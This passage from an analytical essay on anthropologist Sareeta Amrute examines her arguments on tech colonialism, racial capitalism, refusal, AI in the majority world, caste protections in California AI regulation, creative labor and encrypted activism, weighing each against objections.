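Both sets of figures can be correct, because the two groups had different rates of rearrest. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 25 of the 100 in group B. The software flags 50 people in A and 25 in B, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend, or 40 percent, and 10 of the 75 in B, or 13 percent. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, an imperfect test generally can't equalize both measures across them.

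Amrute gives only ProPublica's side. The figures support her point that the burden of mistakes was uneven, but whether the software was unfair depends on the measure of fairness. Northpointe's answer also has a weakness, because it relies on arrest data, and police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct.

### Is "colonial" the right word?

Amrute's five features could describe relationships that people wouldn't normally call colonial. A mining company that owns a town in its own country might look down on the miners, extract the minerals, underpay the miners, leave them with dirty water and run the school for everyone's good. Rule by an outside power seems to be missing. Amrute starts with a definition of colonialism that includes such rule, as full or partial control over another country, territory or people, but she finds that definition too narrow. Her conclusion then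 covers women, immigrants in Europe, the Global South, and Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities in North America.

One reply is that empires have not always governed territory directly. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* raises the possibility of an empire that works through the dollar, international financial institutions or military bases, and notes that chartered companies carried out the first phase of imperial conquest. But it also treats empire as a form of statecraft, and says most scholars thought the age of the company-state was over. Amrute herself replies that colonialism is a relationship, and can outlast formal empire. She adds that former colonies such as India now have colonial ambitions of their own, and that parts of the "South" exist inside rich countries.

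Her reply works best where a colonial history can be traced, as with Indigenous data or coding work that firms send to India. It explains much less about women in general, whose situation could be described just as well as "exploitation" or "discrimination."

Amrute makes a similar complaint about a rival term, "data colonialism". In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue that companies are appropriating social life by extracting data from it. They accept that the scale and methods differ from those of historical colonialism, but they think the underlying drive to acquire "territory" and resources is the same. Amrute agrees that data extraction is important, but she objects that a focus on data leaves out mining and the particular position of former colonies and of peoples who are still colonized. On Data & Society's *Becoming Data Episode 5*, she also objected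 that people often apply the term only outside the West or only to extraction, when labor and desire matter as well. She thought it was a good name for a field of study but not very useful for analysis, and preferred to name specific processes, such as surveillance.

In *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, Calzati makes the related criticism that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as having a fixed essence and overlook its material history. The complaint about geography fits Couldry and Mejias less well, because their 2019 argument was about humanity as a whole, and *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies the idea to the American government.

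When the podcast's host asked for an example of data colonialism, Amrute said she couldn't give one, "because it's not just one thing". Her advice to use more specific terms also applies to "tech colonialism", because it covers mines, Uber, prison sensors and the self-regard of engineers.

### Racial capitalism and the limits of inclusion

Amrute's broader framework is racial capitalism, the view that making profit and sorting people by race depend on each other. She credits it to the scholar Cedric Robinson, who argued that Europeans were sorting one another by race before industrial capitalism existed, and that capitalism absorbed these divisions as it grew. Most Marxists had treated racism as a complication that came after the exploitation of labor.

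For Amrute, this explains why including more people can't be the whole answer. She told the Social Science Research Council that Americans tend to think access will solve the problem. She said she had nothing against access, but that people should also ask what a group is being included in, and on what terms. She uses the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom's term "predatory inclusion" for bringing people into a system in a way that exploits them. A facial recognition program that made fewer mistakes with darker faces would correct an exclusion, but it would also help the police track the same people more reliably.

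Economists have a standard objection to the idea that profit depends on racism. Gary Becker argued that an employer who turns away good workers because of their race has to pay more for the rest, so less prejudiced competitors should win. This argument is strongest when firms exclude workers outright. The Berlin firms hired Indian programmers but mostly gave them repetitive, lower-paid work, so sorting by race could save money.

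It is harder to show that capitalism needs race in particular. Amrute told the UCI School of Social Sciences that caste is also a major way in which exclusion, hierarchy and value operate, and that it is now a huge issue in the technology industry. If caste can serve the same function as race, employers may profit from whatever ranking is available.

Inclusion also matters more in some of Amrute's own examples than her general argument suggests. Dalit users on Twitter needed the company to add one word to a menu. She thought this was important for their dignity and because it would let the company count the abuse, which might lead to further changes.

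### Refusal and counter-conduct

In the abstract for the keynote, Amrute (2019) wrote that listing harms casts whole populations as victims. Much of the talk does list harms, but she ends with things her listeners could try at work. She suggests joining existing organizations, such as worker-owned technology cooperatives or Data for Black Lives, and taking smaller steps, such as passing on a guide to interviewing at a technology company instead of inventing something new. She concedes that deadlines, job descriptions and high salaries will get in the way. She has also acknowledged to Jennings that institutions have co-opted the word "decolonize".

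Refusal means declining to take part in something one knows to be harmful. Amrute takes the term "informed refusal" from Benjamin, and her main example is Project Maven. She says this refusal led to a walkout, though the November 2018 walkout at Google was over sexual harassment. The obvious objection to refusing is that another company will take the contract. Amrute lists this belief among the pressures that keep people from acting, but she doesn't show that it is wrong.

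Refusal is also much harder for some people than for others. On the Data & Society podcast, the media scholar Emiliano Treré said that gig workers he had interviewed in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico could not disconnect from their apps because they needed the apps to survive. The people who take breaks from technology are often well-paid tech employees, who come back refreshed and ready to work.

Counter-conduct is an option for people who can't leave. Amrute takes the term from the philosopher Michel Foucault and uses it to mean acting differently within a system instead of opposing it from outside. "Conduct" here means both how other people direct our lives and how we conduct ourselves. She told Jennings that counter-conducts come out of the same structures as ordinary behavior but "move in a different direction". Her standard example is the programmers who made their code hard for a successor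 to follow.

On the podcast, Amrute called this a "tempered or minor form of resistance", because the programmers still wanted middle-class success and didn't challenge the wider economy. It could also backfire, since a firm might stop hiring a coder who seemed uncooperative. Because managers judged Indian programmers as a group, the firm might also move the work to another country.

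## AI, creative labor and trust online

### The majority world as a standpoint

Amrute's work on AI starts from the complaint that the usual story about it leaves out most of the world's people. In September 2022 she published *A Primer on AI in/from the Majority World* with Ranjit Singh and Rigoberto Lara Guzmán, who worked with her at Data & Society. The reading guide collects more than 160 books, articles, podcasts and other works. All three edited it, and Amrute is credited with the concept in the Spanish edition, *Una guía para entender la inteligencia artificial (IA) en/desde el mundo mayoritario* (2022).

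"Majority world" is another name for the countries often called the Global South. The Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam coined the term to point out that most people live there. Unlike "developing country," it describes a place by what it has rather than what it lacks.

Amrute and her co-authors treat the majority world both as a place to study and as a standpoint for looking at technology anywhere. A researcher studying the place would treat a Kenyan payment system as an invention in its own right rather than a late copy of something American. Using the majority world as a standpoint would mean starting with the people who live with a system and asking what its designers had overlooked.

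In *AI and the Majority World*, where all three authors spoke to Hom, Singh said that some digital lenders, especially in Kenya, use people's social relations to predict whether they will repay a loan. A lender may see this as a way to reach customers who have no credit history. Singh focused on the borrowers, who face high interest rates and have few options when they are already short of money. He also asked whether the data belongs to the person, the community or the state. If the data describes a whole family, one borrower's consent hardly seems enough.

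Amrute's own remarks in the interview were more general. Her one word for AI in the majority world was "troubled". She said feminist scholars had shown that the term AI reinforces "a very male, very white, very colonial idea of intelligence". She also said that AI in North Africa was largely about policing and surveillance, while sub-Saharan Africa had development experiments that claimed to help people but didn't serve them. She traced the difference to the two regions' colonial histories but named no system in either region. The contrast is too sweeping. Singh had just mentioned the success of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, which plenty of people find useful.

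Amrute was careful with the word "decolonial". She said it came from Latin America and Indigenous North America and belongs to movements that want to regain sovereignty over stolen land. She cited Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's argument that decolonization is not a metaphor. This is hard to reconcile with her own, much broader phrase "tech colonialism", because if decolonizing means giving back land, it is unclear what decolonizing a company like Uber would involve.

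The primer has twelve topics in three groups. The first covers local ways of thinking, such as Indigenous protocols and anti-caste cultures. The second covers longer histories, including migration and labor, and the third covers broad themes such as surveillance and extraction. Amrute and colleagues warn that the broad themes can hide differences when people use them alone, and they suggest combining topics from different groups. A reader might ask, for instance, what African forms of modern life show about how old development projects led to extraction.

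They describe AI as partly predictive statistics and partly a marketing strategy. They say its promoters promise that patterns in past data can solve almost any problem, from removing hate speech to tracking forest fires. They wrote this shortly before ChatGPT came out, and their description fits credit scoring better than a system that writes software. They also argue, in a point that still holds, that AI looks detached from social life but depends on people's work and assumptions. They ask how and why companies hide this. They leave open whether a feminist and decolonial approach should bring more voices into AI or sometimes reject it altogether.

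The term "majority world" can't settle whose view to start from, because it covers both a billionaire in Mumbai and a cobalt miner in Congo. The authors partly anticipate this by asking readers to consider inequality within each world and what the term leaves out. They also invited people to look for gaps in the collection. At a conference workshop described by Amrute, Guzmán and Singh (2023) in *AI in/from the Majority World*, small groups had 40 minutes to design a week of a university course from the project's online library, which by then held 666 entries. One gap is that the project's collaborators, according to the workshop description, are on four continents that don't include Africa, although one of the twelve topics is African technology.

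### Caste and the regulation of AI

In *Want to Know About the Future of AI Equity?* (2023), an article for Tech Policy Press, Amrute argued that two California bills would work well together. SB-403 would have named caste in the state's anti-discrimination laws. AB-331 dealt with automated tools for decisions such as hiring, credit and criminal sentencing. Companies that develop or use these tools would have had to assess them for discrimination, publish the results and send them to the state's Civil Rights Department. State prosecutors could have sued over discriminatory tools, and so could individuals from 2026.

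AB-331 covered every category that Californian law protects. If SB-403 had added caste to the list, a hiring program that discriminated by caste would also have violated AB-331. The assessments in AB-331 were similar to the algorithmic impact assessments that Amrute, in 2020, had expected to become prominent.

A program can discriminate by caste without data on anyone's caste. Many hiring tools look for traits that a company's current employees share, such as a particular college or hobby. If members of oppressed castes have historically been unable to enter that college, the program will tend to reject them while appearing to select only on education. Amrute thought that tenant-screening software could do the same with language or neighborhood. The mechanism is plausible, and studies of race and gender have found similar ones, but she acknowledged that there was little research on caste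 itself.

She returned to the problem in October 2023 in *Why Tech Policy Advocates Should Think about Caste Protections*, writing that nobody yet knew how to audit an algorithm for caste discrimination. Suppose 100 people from dominant castes and 100 similarly qualified people from oppressed castes apply for a job, and a program passes 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. If the groups differed by race or gender, an auditor could compare the two rates and see the disparity. But American employers rarely record caste, so the auditor wouldn't know which applicants belonged to which group.

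Amrute suggested adversarial audits, access to the systems' inner workings, and a role for community groups in deciding which questions to ask. In an adversarial audit, outsiders test a system without relying on its owner's cooperation. They might submit pairs of résumés that are identical except for a club associated with one caste, and see which the program prefers. This would work less well with colleges, because a college can signal both caste and academic standing. Access to the system could help, since an auditor could see how much weight the program gave to the college. Amrute didn't discuss how to protect applicants' personal data during an inspection, or who would choose the community groups.

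Amrute wrote the October article to urge Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB-403. She had spoken to Nirmal Singh, a physician from the Ravidassia Sikh community who was on hunger strike for the bill and hoped it would act "like a stoplight" and deter discrimination. Five days later Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it unnecessary because California already banned discrimination based on ancestry. AB-331 had stalled in a committee that spring.

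If Newsom was right that California's ban on ancestry discrimination covers caste, a program that discriminates by caste may already be illegal there. But Amrute supported the bill partly for practical reasons. She thought naming caste in the law would help investigators recognize caste discrimination and encourage people to report it, including workers on temporary visas who feared reprisals. The lack of a caste option in Twitter's reporting menu supports her view.

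Opponents of SB-403 argued that it would lead to discrimination against South Asian Hindus. Amrute replied that the bill added to existing protections and that religious discrimination would stay illegal. This is true, but it doesn't fully address their worry that employers would start to view Hindu staff with suspicion, because a law can make discrimination more likely even while forbidding it. Neither side had much evidence about how employers would behave, since Seattle had banned caste discrimination only that February and no state had done so.

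Both articles deal with discrimination. Amrute doesn't discuss catastrophic risks, such as AI causing mass deaths or escaping human control, in either article or in the interview with Hom, so her views on them can't be inferred from these sources. The safety research mentioned in her New School profile concerns people's safety online under surveillance, rather than AI safety in the usual sense of keeping AI systems from behaving dangerously.

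### Anthropologists and computer scientists

Amrute has also written about AI for academic readers. *Antipode*, a journal of radical geography, published "Thinking the Unthinkable in AI" in July 2025. The *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes her chapter "Narrative frames and re-framing narratives" in its section on coloniality, bias and disinformation. The New School lists "Weapons of the Snake", in *Current Anthropology*, among her recent publications.

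In March 2025 Amrute spent a week at a symposium in Warth, Switzerland, run by the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology. Rumi Chunara of New York University and Michael Ralph of Howard University organized it, and the eleven participants included Lilly Irani. The organizers' statement appears in the foundation's *AI as a Social Science* (2025).

Chunara and Ralph argued that attempts to make AI ethical are still based on the idea of a lone individual choosing from a set of options. They wanted researchers to start from the ways people depend on one another. In a conventional study of the Kenyan lenders, researchers might examine whether the program judged each applicant accurately. If they followed the organizers' approach, they might also examine how relatives share debts and what happens among them when the program turns one of them down.

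The organizers, Chunara and Ralph, also criticized their own side. They wrote that anthropologists had largely given up building models of society that could offer practical insight, and that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were often too dismissive of AI. They hoped the two fields could form a new science together. Amrute took part, but the foundation's account doesn't record what she said or whether she agreed.

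### The creative labor lab

In Berlin, Amrute studied programmers who mostly got the repetitive part of the work, and at Parsons she now studies creative workers. Her lab with Andrew Shea looks at how AI is changing art, design, writing and related fields, both for freelancers and inside institutions. According to The New School's *Lab for AI, Ethics, and Creative Labor*, the lab is interested in authorship, skill and how creative industries decide what work is worth. It plans to work with creative communities and industry organizations, and to develop experimental tools.

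The lab's record is hard to judge so far. The New School's profile *Andrew Shea* says the lab has held several events and launched studies, but it doesn't name them or give any results. Shea's best-known tool in this area, the Creative AI Magnifier, is a separate project. He made it through his own design studio with the developer Jay Tobin, according to *Andrew Shea, Associate Professor of Integrated Design, Creates New Tool to Address* in The New School News. Users answer prompts about matters such as authenticity, data ethics and sustainability, and the website draws a picture of what they care about most.

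The Magnifier helps individuals think. An illustrator might learn from it that she objects to image generators, but this won't give her much bargaining power with a client who wants cheaper pictures quickly. The lab's plan to build coalitions addresses this problem better, because illustrators could negotiate as a group for terms that none of them could get alone. The plan also fits Amrute's view that companies change mostly under organized pressure.

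According to Amrute's faculty profile, the lab wants a future for creativity that "preserves livelihoods and craft". These aims can conflict. A designer might keep her income by letting AI do the drawing she trained for, or keep drawing by hand and lose clients. Industry partners may care about neither aim. Studies of earnings and working hours would help show which of these is happening, and to whom.

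### Trust, encryption and dissent

The activists Amrute studies for her second book talk to one another through encrypted technology. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can a government that orders the company to hand it over.

Encryption does not protect everything. The messaging company may still know who contacted whom and when. The police can seize an unlocked phone, and anyone in a group chat can take a screenshot. Activists therefore have to decide whom to let in, how long to keep messages, and what to do if the police arrest a member. In community-based cybersecurity, trust among members matters as much as the software. People who know one another work out their protection together instead of leaving it to a company or to each person's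 choice of password.

Amrute connects this research with democracy, which she believes depends on dissent. Her Russell Sage project also dealt with dissent. Encryption matters to dissent because people who expect the authorities to read their messages may never start to organize, so their objections go unheard.

Encryption protects every kind of dissenter. Members of the Oath Keepers, an American far-right militia, used the encrypted app Signal before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Anyone who bases democracy on dissent needs a way to distinguish such a group from a peaceful campaign, which the software can't provide. The case also weakens the argument that encryption puts criminals beyond the reach of the law, because prosecutors still obtained many of the messages and used them in court.

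Secrecy also makes the activists hard to study. An activist group has more reason than a Berlin software firm to turn an anthropologist away, because her notes could put its members at risk. The groups that agree to take part may be those that already feel fairly safe.

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, which tests several of Amrute's claims about coding as labor. Her idea of "proprietary freedom" is the most exposed, because a model can read an uncommented program and describe what each part does. Leaving code uncommented, the trick Bipin joked about, probably gives programmers less security than it did. Her claim that coding is bodily work now applies more to the people who check a model's output late at night than to the writing itself. Her account of how firms treat programmers as replaceable looks stronger, now that the "holy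 grail" Michael described to her is much closer. But the laboratories employ some of the best-paid engineers in the world, and their experience doesn't show what has happened to programmers on short contracts in Berlin or Hyderabad, or whether managers now sort people by origin when they decide who supervises the machines and who fixes their mistakes. Amrute doesn't address AI-written code in the California articles or the interview with Hom, and she published the Berlin book years before models could do this work.
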